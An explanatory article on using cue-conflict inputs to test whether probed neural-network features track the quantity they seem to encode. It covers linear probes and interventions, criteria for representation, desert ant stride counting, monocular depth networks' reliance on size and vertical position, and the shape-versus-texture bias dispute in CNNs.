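# Testing by cue conflict whether learned features track the quantities they seem to encode

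## What it means for an internal signal to track a quantity

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training. Researchers who look inside trained networks often find a signal that rises and falls with some property of the input, such as the distance to an object, the number of dots in a picture, or the length so far of a line of text. This doesn't establish that the network represents that property, because in ordinary data such properties vary together with others. Nearer objects tend to look larger, and more dots usually cover more area, so a signal that tracks apparent size or covered area will look just like one that tracks distance or number.

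The *quantity* is the property that a signal supposedly encodes. A *correlate*, or *rival cue*, is another property that usually varies with the quantity and could explain the signal instead. A *cue conflict* is an input on which the quantity and a correlate imply different answers. A cue-conflict test uses such inputs to find out which of the two the signal tracks. Researchers in animal behaviour have long used such tests, and the best-known version in machine learning gives image classifiers pictures in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture.

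### Activations, probes and interventions

A network processes an input in layers, and the numbers it computes at a given layer are its *activations* there. Together they form a vector that may have thousands of dimensions. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the network at such a layer into an upstream part, which turns the input *s* into the vector *h*(*s*), and a downstream part, which turns *h*(*s*) into the output. In this simplest case, any information about the input that the downstream part uses must be in *h*(*s*).

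A *probe* is a second, much simpler model that a researcher trains to predict a property from *h*(*s*) alone. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Its weights define a *direction*, a line in activation space along which the property varies. A few such directions together span a *subspace*. If the probe predicts well on inputs held back from its training, the property is *decodable*. A common score is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a fully reversed ranking scores 0.

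An *intervention* changes a network's activations as it runs to see how this affects the output. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activation vector, and ablation removes the vector's component along that direction. *Patching* replaces the activations with those recorded on another input. Any large enough change to the activations will disturb the network, so a careful experimenter repeats the procedure along a *control direction* that is random or otherwise irrelevant.

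The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. It is harder to establish what we can conclude from such a catalogue.

### Why a high score cannot settle it

Put the quantity *Q* and the correlate *C* on a common scale, and write the signal as a weighted sum:

signal = *aQ* + *bC*

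Suppose that *C* equals *Q* on every input in the data. The signal is then (*a* + *b*)*Q*, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If the signal rises by one unit for each unit of *Q*, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, or *a* = 3 and *b* = −2. Adding more examples in which *C* equals *Q* would not distinguish between these pairs of weights.

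When the correlation *r* is high but not perfect, a regression can in principle recover the weights, but the estimates are imprecise. The variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*²), which is about 10 when *r* is 0.95 and about 50 when *r* is 0.99.

A conflict input measures the weights directly. If *C* changes by one unit while *Q* stays fixed, the signal changes by *b*. On ordinary data, where *Q* and *C* change together, the same step would have changed the signal by *a* + *b*. The ratio *b*/(*a* + *b*) is the *cue weight*, which is how far an estimate moves when one cue changes, divided by how far it would move if that cue alone determined it. Zero means that the cue has no effect on the estimate, and one means that it fully determines the estimate.

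Accuracy figures have the same problem. Suppose the task is to pick the closer object in each of 1,000 ordinary pairs, and the closer object looks larger in 950 of them. A signal that follows only apparent size gets those 950 right, so its accuracy is 95%. A signal that follows distance but errs 5% of the time, regardless of the sizes, is also 95% accurate. The other 50 pairs distinguish the two signals, because the first gets none of them right and the second gets about 95%.

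This work often uses three kinds of test set. The correlate agrees with the quantity in a *consistent* set, disagrees with it in a *conflict* set, and is statistically independent of it in a *decorrelated* set.

| What the signal follows | Ordinary pairs | Consistent set | Conflict set | Decorrelated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent size only | 95% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Distance, with 5% errors | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
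| Apparent size, upside down | 5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The bottom row shows why a conflict set is not enough by itself. A signal that always favours the smaller-looking object scores perfectly on the conflict set, even though it does not track distance. Klein (2026) makes this point in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, which calls the conflict set a stress test rather than a measure of validity.

Klein also shows that a signal can rank inputs perfectly by the target *T* while still depending on a nuisance *N* (Klein's word for a correlate), even after the correlation between them is broken. Let *T* and *N* each be 0 or 1, and compare a signal equal to *T* with one equal to *T* + α*N*, where α lies between 0 and 1. The mixed signal is at least 1 for every positive case and at most α for every negative case, so both signals have an AUROC of 1 on any mix of inputs. That includes the conflict set,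 where the mixed signal is 1 for positives and α for negatives. With α at 0.8, the signal is badly contaminated by *N* but still gets a perfect score. Ranking scores show which influence is stronger, but measuring the weaker one requires changing it and seeing how far the signal moves.

Klein tested this with probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the probes were meant to score whether a restaurant review praised the service, and praise for the food was the nuisance. Klein trained them on data in which the two agreed in 90% of cases. The dataset included versions of the test reviews that human writers had changed to reverse the verdict on the food but not on the service, and Klein compared the probes' scores on the original and rewritten reviews. Among Qwen probes whose accuracy was statistically tied with the best, the rewriting shifted the service score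 by 54% to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. For Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%. In another setting, the probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' almost perfectly, but switching the person's gender still moved the scores of equally accurate Qwen probes by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses.

When Klein trained probes on data in which the nuisance was uncorrelated with the target, most of the systematic shift disappeared, though less of it did for the restaurant reviews. Probes also absorbed a nuisance that has no natural tie to the target. Reviewers write in the first person about equally often whether or not they liked a product, but probes picked up that feature when the training sample paired it with negative reviews. A misleading signal can therefore come from correlations in the researcher's training data for the probe, and may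 show nothing about what the network uses in its computation.

### Ants on stilts

Desert ants (*Cataglyphis*) wander in search of food and then walk straight home, which requires some internal estimate of how far they have come. An ant's strides are normally fairly constant in length, so the number of strides rises with the distance walked. Energy spent, walking time and the flow of the ground past the eyes usually rise too.

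In an experiment published in 2006, biologists changed the length of ants' strides without changing the distance back to the nest. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder, then caught them, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, cut the legs of others to stumps, and released them in a parallel test channel. An ant that has covered the distance it expects makes a U-turn and paces back and forth in search of the nest, so the turning point shows its estimate of the distance. With 25 ants in each group, the median turning point was 10.20 m for untouched ants, 15.30 m for ants on stilts and 5.75 m for ants on stumps. If the ants had been measuring true ground distance, all three groups would have turned near 10 m.

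To check whether the surgery itself had upset the ants, the experimenters put them back in the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. The stride count was now the same in both directions, and the ants searched at 10.55 m on stilts and 10.25 m on stumps.

The experiment with stilts and stumps identified stride-counting as the dominant cue but did not rule out another. From high-speed film of the altered strides, the researchers later predicted that pure stride-counting would carry ants on stilts about 32% too far and stop ants on stumps about 28% short. The actual errors were 50% and 44%. Injury or fatigue would shorten every walk, so neither explains both discrepancies. Optic flow might have contributed, since an ant on stumps has its eyes nearer the ground and sees it stream past faster, though the experimenters had suppressed visual detail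 in the channel and doubted that the effect was large. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes two odometers in *Cataglyphis*, one integrating strides and one integrating optic flow.

The ants' estimate works in daily life and fails only when someone changes the length of an ant's legs between the way out and the way back.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says that a network represents distance may mean that a signal correlates with distance, that the signal keeps tracking distance when the usual cues disagree, that the network uses the signal, or that the signal can misrepresent distance. A signal can meet some of these conditions but not others.

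Harding's paper draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to offer three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must bear *information* about the property, the system must *use* that information to perform its task, and *misrepresentation* must be possible, at least in principle, so that the activations for some input could indicate the property incorrectly. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a strict definition.

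Information is the easiest to establish, because a successful probe is enough. The mutual information between property *Z* and activations *h* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below that remainder, so a low error guarantees that the information is there. But a pure correlate passes too. If two answers are equally likely and the cue agrees with the right one 95% of the time, a signal that encodes only the cue carries about 0.71 of the 1 bit there is to know.

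Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Harding requires the correlation to hold for a single underlying reason rather than by coincidence, and treats success on unseen inputs as the sign of such a reason. This test is too weak here because unseen inputs from the same source contain the same correlation between cue and quantity, so a signal that tracks only the cue also passes. That a signal follows the quantity when the two conflict is therefore an extra claim, and testing it requires measuring the information over a different set of inputs.

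To test whether a system uses the information a vector carries about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces that information, as measured by every plausible probe, while leaving the vector otherwise unchanged. If the system's output then gets worse, the system was using the information. This intervention is hard to carry out because nobody knows exactly how the downstream layers decode the vector, and because the same activations carry information about many properties. The second problem is worse when properties are correlated, since an ablation aimed at distance may also remove information about apparent size.

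A lot of decodable information has little effect on behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that, in small networks trained on nested brackets, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Ablating depth did not reduce performance on the harder test sets, although other interventions showed that the ablated directions are involved in routing information between positions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the same internal features by how heavily a probe weights them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False", and concludes that many of the probe's features are readouts rather than drivers of that choice. A model can also encode the correct quantity when cues conflict and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language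 Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) decoded the right depth order in 99.0% of pairs with misleading vertical positions, while the model answered 42.8% correctly.

The opposite mistake, inferring from a successful intervention that a signal tracks a quantity, does more damage because the intervention looks convincing. Suppose a model judges distance by apparent size. Pushing its activations along the size direction will change its answers about distance, and a researcher who had labelled that direction "distance" would take the change as confirmation. Barez and colleagues accept that steering shows causal influence but not that it explains the mechanism, since one push may shift several features at once. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a representation from interpreting it, since one can locate, measure and reliably manipulate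 a structure without knowing which distinction it encodes.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list. One reason to include it is that information alone, as the philosopher Fred Dretske understands it, leaves no room for mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Harding's reason for including the possibility of error is that misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, and so leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria.

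The criterion matters for cue-conflict work because it affects how we describe a failed test. We could say that an ant on stilts has a wrong estimate of distance or a correct count of strides, and the points where it turns fit both descriptions. Harding's account would support the first because it ties error to the task. The ant uses the signal to get home, and it acts as if the nest were somewhere it is not. On this view, a signal that depends on a cue may still represent the quantity, but unreliably. Every measuring instrument depends on some cue, as a mercury thermometer depends on the length of a column. A failed conflict test shows where the signal will go wrong, but showing that the signal never represented the quantity requires a further argument.

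In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give a longer list of criteria for a more ambitious notion, an internal state of a language model that counts as a belief. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each a matter of degree. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information. They consider a separate requirement for misrepresentation redundant, because anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. They also consider accuracy alone insufficient, because the settled facts that make usable test questions are also widely believed and easy to look up, so a probe for truth may track one of those properties instead.

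Their two additional standards also apply well to quantities. *Coherence* requires that the readings fit together. If A reads as closer than B, and B as closer than C, then A should read as closer than C, and rewording the question should not change the readings. *Uniformity* requires that the same decoding scheme work across different subject matter. A direction that tracks distance in street scenes should also track it in kitchens, where distance may correlate with different cues. Coherence is the weaker safeguard here, because a direction that tracked apparent size instead of distance would also order objects consistently.

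### The order of a full test

The study by Zou and Marttinen follows most of the steps below.

1. Name the quantity and list the correlates that could produce the same signal. The test can clear a signal only of the rivals on the list.
2. Build consistent, conflict and decorrelated sets of inputs.
3. Check that the inputs are what they should be. Zou and Marttinen measured size and position in the finished images and adjusted each scene until the intended relation held. Klein had two language models judge every rewritten text, and for the restaurant reviews both accepted only 41% of the edits.
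4. Train the probe on decorrelated inputs, so that it has no reason to absorb the cue, and then apply it to the conflict set.
5. Change the quantity and each cue one at a time, and measure how far the signal moves. This yields the cue weights that ranking scores conceal.
6. Intervene on the signal, with control directions for comparison. Conflict inputs are the most informative place to do it, because there a push towards the quantity's answer is also a push away from the cue's.
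7. Repeat the readings and interventions on inputs from a different source before judging how robust the signal is. The correlates that matter there may be ones that nobody put on the first list.

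## Naming the rival cues and building inputs on which they disagree

The distance from a camera to a car is a good quantity to practise on, because simple geometry connects it to its cues and monocular depth networks are built to estimate it. These networks take a single image and output a distance for every pixel. They have no second view to triangulate from, so they have to rely on cues within the picture.

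### Where a list of rivals comes from

One way to start the list is to work out how anyone could get the answer. Suppose that a camera has a focal length of *f* pixels and that a car of true height *H* appears *h* pixels tall. Its distance is

*Z* = *fH*/*h*

and a network that has learned how tall cars are could use this. It could also use the point where the tyres meet the road. If the camera is level and *Y* metres above flat ground, and this contact point appears *y* pixels below the horizon, then

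*Z* = *fY*/*y*

The second formula works for an object of any size, but only if the ground is flat and the camera stays fixed. We can reasonably treat the two formulas as rival accounts of what a network has learned, as van Dijk and de Croon did in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019).

The constants in the formulas belong on the list too, because a network trained with one camera may have absorbed their values. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, give the second formula for a camera tilted by an angle θ. If *v* is the number of pixels from the image centre down to the contact point, and θ is positive for an upward tilt, then

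*Z* = *fY*/(*v* cos θ − *f* sin θ)

A network trained only on images with θ near zero can fit them without learning the rest of this formula. *GenDepth* (2023) tests a trained network by changing normally constant camera settings one at a time, such as the pitch (the up-and-down tilt) from 0° to −10°. On a drone, the camera's height and tilt keep changing, so *DAPM* (2026) gives its network an extra input, the depth that flat ground would have from the current camera position.

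Research on human vision supplies more candidate cues. Van Dijk and de Croon began with eight pictorial cues, including haze, focus blur, shading and the fineness of surface texture. They judged six unlikely to help in their driving images, without measuring their effect. Haze, for example, matters only over kilometres. A more empirical approach is to edit images to suppress one family of cues at a time and record which internal features respond. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) did this with DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and sorted its depth-related features into those sensitive to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in texture. The sorting is incomplete because some features were sensitive to more than one kind of cue.

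The next step is to find out how often each cue agrees with the quantity in natural data. This requires an independent measurement of the quantity, so Zou and Marttinen compared the order implied by each cue in photographs with readings from a depth sensor. Sometimes knowing how the data was collected is enough. In the KITTI driving dataset, on which many depth networks train, vertical position is a nearly perfect guide to distance because the camera was bolted to a car. Photographs in general show the same regularity more weakly. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, estimated the sideways tilt of 20,000 random images and found that most were close to level, which keeps distant ground above near ground in the frame.

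The architecture can make one cue easier to compute than another. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and attaches a position code to each, so vertical position is available from the start, while apparent size requires finding an object's outline. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, flipping the vertical position codes changed answers about depth 25 to 36 percentage points more often when the original answer fitted the rule "higher means farther".

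### A car at 20 metres

Suppose a camera with *f* = 700 pixels is mounted 1.65 m above the road and views a car 1.5 m high. At 20 m, the car is 700 × 1.5/20 = 52.5 pixels tall in the image, and its contact point lies 700 × 1.65/20 = 57.75 pixels below the horizon. An experimenter can edit the image and calculate what each formula would give.

| Picture of the car | Height (pixels) | Contact point below horizon (pixels) | Distance implied by size | Distance implied by position |
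|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, at 20 m | 52.5 | 57.75 | 20 m | 20 m |
| Unedited, at 40 m | 26.25 | 28.9 | 40 m | 40 m |
| Height doubled | 105 | 57.75 | 10 m | 20 m |
| Contact point raised | 52.5 | 28.9 | 20 m | 40 m |
| Both edits | 105 | 28.9 | 10 m | 40 m |
| Height increased by 5% | 55.1 | 57.75 | 19.05 m | 20 m |

Suppose that doubling the car's height moves a network's distance estimate from 20 m to 17 m. If the network relied only on size, the estimate would have dropped by 10 m. It dropped by 3 m, so the cue weight of size is 3/10, or 0.3.

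An edited picture also needs a true distance to judge estimates against. The car of doubled height looks just as a 3 m tall car would at 20 m, so position still gives the correct distance. Raising a car's contact point without shrinking the car gives a picture of a 3 m car at 40 m, and position is again correct. To make position misleading, the experimenter has to change the camera or the ground. If the camera were 1.2 m above the road, the contact point of a car at 20 m would lie 42 pixels below the horizon. A network that relied on position and assumed the usual camera height would estimate 27.5 m, although the car's apparent size would still imply 20 m.

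### What each design can show

Changing one cue while holding the other fixed gives the weight of the cue that changed. But the fixed cue is still present, and it implies that the distance has not changed. *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* (Landy, Maloney and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes, for human vision, a missing cue from a cue that indicates zero depth. A network might use size only when the contact point is hidden. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the contact point from the images altogether.

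A full conflict, in which the cues imply opposite answers, suits systems that only choose between options, but it shows little beyond which cue determines the choice. Suppose a network judges which of two cars is nearer. One is an ordinary car at 20 m, and the other is at 25 m but has been doubled in height, so its size implies 12.5 m. With a weight *w* on size, the estimate for the second car is 25 − 12.5*w*, which drops below 20 m once *w* exceeds 0.4. Leaving noise aside, a network with a weight of 0.39 scores 100% on such pairs and one with a weight of 0.41 scores 0%, though they use the cues in almost the same way.

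In a decorrelated set, the experimenter draws size and position independently, and a regression of the estimates on the two implied distances yields both weights at once. But independent draws over the whole range produce some very odd pictures, such as a car whose size implies 10 m and whose position implies 60 m. A milder version keeps each scene at its natural distance, changes both cues independently by a few per cent and regresses the change in the estimate on the two changes. The cues stay correlated across scenes, but the changes are uncorrelated, which is enough to separate the weights.

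A graded series of inputs moves from cue agreement to cue conflict in steps. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) uses one to test vision-language models, changing the relative sizes of two objects until the farther one appears much larger. If a network outputs a distance, the slope of its estimate near the point of agreement gives the cue's weight, and any bend further out shows where that weight starts to change.

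### Small conflicts and the origin of cue weights

The cue weight comes from research on human depth perception. *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion* (Young, Landy and Maloney, 1993) measured it by slightly changing the depth that one cue implied and seeing how far the perceived depth moved. Perceived depth can't be observed directly, so the method relies on matching. *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule* (Landy, Maloney and Young) describes an earlier experiment that used computer-drawn cylinders with dark spots, rocking back and forth. The viewer picked the deeper of two cylinders, one in which the spots' shapes and motion implied the same depth and one in which they implied different depths. The perceived depth of the conflicting cylinder was the depth of the consistent one at which the viewer chose each equally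 often. With the depth from motion held at 6.6 cm and the depth from texture running from 4.4 to 8.8 cm, the matches fell on a straight line with a slope of 0.62, which is the weight of texture. Randomly varying the spots' shapes made texture less reliable and reduced its weight to 0.41, then to 0.18 with more variation. These figures come from a single viewer, one of the three researchers, but the 1993 study also found that noise in one cue shifted weight to the other.

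A later experiment, published in 2002, predicted the weights in advance. Four people judged the height of a ridge that they could see, feel or both. If two cues have independent errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the weighted average with the least variance gives the first cue a weight of

*w*₁ = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

With touch alone, people could distinguish heights that differed by about 8.5%. With sight alone, they needed a difference of about 4% when the display was clear and 20% when it was noisiest. The formula therefore predicts a weight for vision of about 0.82 with the clear display and 0.15 with the noisiest, and the measured weights were close to these. So a weight above zero on a correlate is not necessarily a defect. An estimator that made the best possible use of size and position would give some weight to each, and it would still be wrong when one of them was misleading.

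Landy and his co-authors also used the weights to look for cues missing from the list. If two cues fully determine the estimate, their separately measured weights should add up to one. With degraded displays the sum was sometimes well below one, which they attribute to other cues that the screen was flat. The same check works for the car, where weights of 0.3 for size and 0.5 for position would leave 0.2 for something that neither edit touched, perhaps the surrounding scene.

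All of these experiments kept most conflicts small, because a large conflict can give a cue a weight near zero even if the cue has a substantial weight in ordinary scenes. If five cues put an object at 2 m and a sixth puts it at 20 m, a sensible estimator discounts the sixth instead of averaging it in, which statisticians call robustness. The evidence that people behave this way was thin at the time. When the cylinder experiment extended the depth from texture to 17.5 cm, the line seemed to flatten, but the experimenters called the data "not compelling", and the 1995 review mentions another experiment in which a linear rule fitted even strong conflicts. The concern also applies to networks, if only because a car of twice the normal height is unlike the cars in the training data. A network might respond to it as it would to a lorry, and the test would no longer measure how the network treats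 cars.

Another problem with large conflicts is that the weight depends on the scale used for distance. The estimate of 17 m gives size a weight of 0.3 in metres, 0.23 on a logarithmic scale, and 0.18 on the scale of inverse distance, which many depth networks output. With a 5% increase in height, a weight of 0.3 in metres corresponds to 0.295 on the logarithmic scale and 0.29 on the inverse scale, so the choice of scale hardly matters.

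Small conflicts require more measurements. If the change in the estimate varies by about 1 m from scene to scene, estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.05 takes 4 scenes with doubled cars but about 440 with cars enlarged by 5%. A mean of 17 m could come from a network that always blends the cues, or from one that gives 10 m in 30% of scenes and 20 m in the rest, so it helps to look at the individual estimates as well as their average.

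### MonoDepth and the pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon studied MonoDepth, a network trained on stereo pairs from KITTI to estimate depth from a single image. At the time, papers on such networks mostly reported accuracy on a test set, and the two researchers knew of no work on how the networks arrived at their estimates. They treated MonoDepth as a black box and ran something close to a perception experiment.

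The researchers cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI scenes where the matching stretch of road was empty. They didn't know each car's true distance, so they used a relative distance, which was 1.0 at the car's original size and position and rose to 3.0 in steps of 0.1. At a relative distance of 2.0, a normal car is half as tall in the image, and the point where it touches the road is half as far below the horizon. In the control set, size and position changed together. In the second set only the position changed, and in the third only the size. They measured the estimated distance by averaging the depth map over a flat patch around the headlights or tail lights, because the car's apparent length might depend on its size even if the distance did not.

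In the control set, the estimates stayed close to the correct values, which rules out the pasting itself as the cause of any failure in the other two sets. When only the position changed, MonoDepth's estimates still followed the distance, but they were slightly too high and much more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimates did not change at all, even when a car shrank to a third of its height with its tyres in the same place.

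Size therefore had a weight of about zero in this test, though it had some effect, given the extra scatter in the position-only set. The overestimate in that set is harder to explain, because the cars there kept their original size, and any ordinary weight on size would have pulled the estimates back towards 1.0 and made them too low.

Vertical position is the right cue in all of these pictures as long as the camera is level and the road is flat. To test whether MonoDepth tracked distance or merely position, the researchers had to look at the camera's pitch, which changes when a car brakes or goes over a bump and shifts the whole scene up or down in the image. A network that located the horizon in each picture could correct for this shift, but one that relied on a fixed camera pitch could not. The researchers fitted a line to the road surface in each depth map, extended it to infinite distance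 to find MonoDepth's implicit horizon, and compared this with the true horizon from laser measurements. The slope of the implicit horizon against the true one was 0.60, where 1 would mean full correction and 0 would mean none.

The horizon in those images moved by only about 10 pixels either way. To cover a wider range and rule out problems with the laser data, the researchers repeated the test by cropping images at different heights. This shifted the scene by up to 30 pixels, equivalent to 2 or 3 degrees of pitch. They measured each estimated shift relative to the network's result for the central crop, and the slope of estimated against true shift was 0.71. MonoDepth therefore detected only part of the tilt, so its estimated distances to obstacles changed with the pitch. Its correction for sideways tilt, or roll, was also too small.

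In the earlier example, tilting the camera up by 1° moves the scene down by about 12 pixels. A network that relied on the car's position in the image and assumed a fixed horizon would place the car at 16.5 m instead of 20 m. A network that corrected for 71% of the shift would place it at about 18.8 m.

Another set of images narrowed down what "position" meant. MonoDepth's depth map showed bare road where a fridge and a dog had been pasted in. Adding a dark shadow underneath made the network detect both. It also detected plain black triangles, at distances that seemed to follow from their lowest points. Removing the middle of a car made little difference, but without the bottom edge the car's two sides appeared as separate thin objects. The cue was therefore the position of a strongly contrasting lower edge, which in KITTI is nearly always the shadow under a car. Testing only "size" and "position"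 would not have revealed this, and it is probably the more important finding for a vehicle that has to stop for a dog.

Van Dijk and de Croon warned that they had tested a single network trained on a single dataset.

### Later depth networks

Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, removed every cue except size by drawing black cylinders on a white background, 23,800 images in all. The networks they tested averaged about 77% accuracy, and three versions of MiDaS, a network trained on a mixture of datasets, averaged 85%. Training data mattered a great deal. Another network, DenseDepth, did better than MiDaS when trained on indoor scenes but was among the worst when trained on the driving scenes in KITTI, which fits the idea that a fixed camera on a flat road leaves little reason to learn about size. The absolute scores are less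 trustworthy than these comparisons because the researchers rescaled and shifted each depth map to match the true one before scoring it. In a scene with two objects, those two adjustments can bring almost any pair of different readings close to the truth.

More recent general-purpose networks draw on a wider range of cues. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, tested 20 pretrained vision models for the depth cues that people use and found these cues mainly in the newer and larger models. The cues can still mislead. Pavement art and painted murals are ready-made conflicts, since perspective and shading suggest depth where the surface is flat. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) is a benchmark of 468 photographs of such scenes, with the illusory regions outlined by hand. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, used a collection of almost 3,000 scenes and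 found that leading depth networks all made serious errors, including those given two or more views.

Camera tilt also remains a problem. Tang and colleagues rotated images from five datasets and measured the average error as a fraction of the true depth.

| Network or training method | Level images | Roll of 0–15° | Roll of 0–45° | Roll of 0–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
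| Depth Anything V2 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| Baseline of Tang and colleagues | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| The same, with randomly rotated training images | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| The same, with extra tasks that rotation leaves unchanged | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.106 |

The error of Depth Anything V2, one of the strongest networks in the comparison, is about a third higher on images with the widest range of tilts than on level images. A network that relied on vertical position as heavily as MonoDepth did would have a larger increase, because vertical position has little to do with distance in a picture turned on its side. But rotation also makes everything else in the picture unfamiliar, so the increase in error doesn't measure how much the network relies on position or any other single cue. Training on extra tasks, such as judging whether an object is partly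 hidden, removed most of the increase.

Koledić and colleagues took a different approach and built the two cues into the network. *GVDepth* produces one depth map meant to rest on object size and another meant to rest on vertical position, together with an uncertainty for each, and combines them as

*D* = (*U*ₚ*D*ₛ + *U*ₛ*D*ₚ)/(*U*ₚ + *U*ₛ)

where *D*ₛ and *U*ₛ are the depth and uncertainty from size, and *D*ₚ and *U*ₚ those from position. This has the same form as the rule for sight and touch, and the weight of size, *U*ₚ/(*U*ₚ + *U*ₛ), is available for every pixel. The names of the two maps do not guarantee their contents, though. Both come from the same image features, and with a single unchanging camera the network could produce either map from either cue. The researchers therefore cropped and resized the training images at random to imitate different cameras, because without that variety,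 they note, the network could simply disregard the intended separation.

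## Checking the conflict test itself: the dispute over shape and texture

Van Dijk and de Croon could change a pasted car's size and position by matching amounts because geometry gives the distance that each cue implies. Most properties have no such formula, so the conflicting cues may be unequal in strength, and the result can then mislead as badly as an ordinary accuracy score. The test that sets an object's shape against its texture has this problem. Shape and texture are not quantities like distance, but the logic is the same, and years of dispute have exposed many of the ways such a test can go wrong.

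### A cat with an elephant's skin

The dispute concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer. CNNs could still classify images with scrambled shapes, even though researchers had commonly assumed that they build edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which lack the original texture, but they had trained on photographs and might have failed simply because such pictures were unfamiliar.

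In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore set the two cues against each other in more natural-looking images. They used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. The texture for a man-made object was often a picture crowded with copies of that object. They used only source pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly.

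Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The CNNs, which had trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet dataset, classified the same images. If *S* answers match the shape and *T* answers match the texture, then

shape bias = *S*/(*S* + *T*)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither cue, as well as the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. The people had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the CNNs had biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

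A shape bias of 22% is not a cue weight of 0.22, because these are full conflicts, which show only which cue won.

### Which cue was stronger?

The comparison is fair only if both cues are still recognisable in the mixed images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture. They got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Someone who can't recognise the texture has only the shape to go by, so some of the human preference for shape may come from textures that were hard to recognise. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the icons were outlines of objects, which may have nudged people towards shape.

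For the CNNs, the imbalance probably went the other way, in favour of texture, because style transfer covers both the object and the background with the texture, and a CNN adds up local evidence from the whole picture. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether a feature's area matters. They trained CNNs on artificial images in which each class combined two of ten features, such as a plus sign, a blue circle or a wavy pattern, and then showed them features from different classes together. The CNNs tended to choose the class of the feature that covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. When the features covered equal numbers of pixels, it did not matter whether a feature was a shape, a texture or a colour.

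They then edited the original cat-and-elephant images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them without retraining it. The last three columns below follow from their shape-bias scores and the share of images on which the network's answer matched either the shape or the texture.

| Version of the images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
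| Object on a landscape | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Object on white | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Object on white, half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Object on white, quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Removing the texture from the background tripled the share of shape answers. Shrinking the object raised the share further, because an object's textured area falls with the square of its size, while the length of its outline falls only in proportion to its size. The same network therefore looks strongly biased towards either texture or shape, depending on the test images.

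Area does not fully explain the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had also filled plain silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and their CNNs still favoured texture, though less than before. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette lacks an object's internal contours, which style transfer keeps. That is plausible, but it means the images in the two experiments differ in how much shape they show as well as in where the texture appears.

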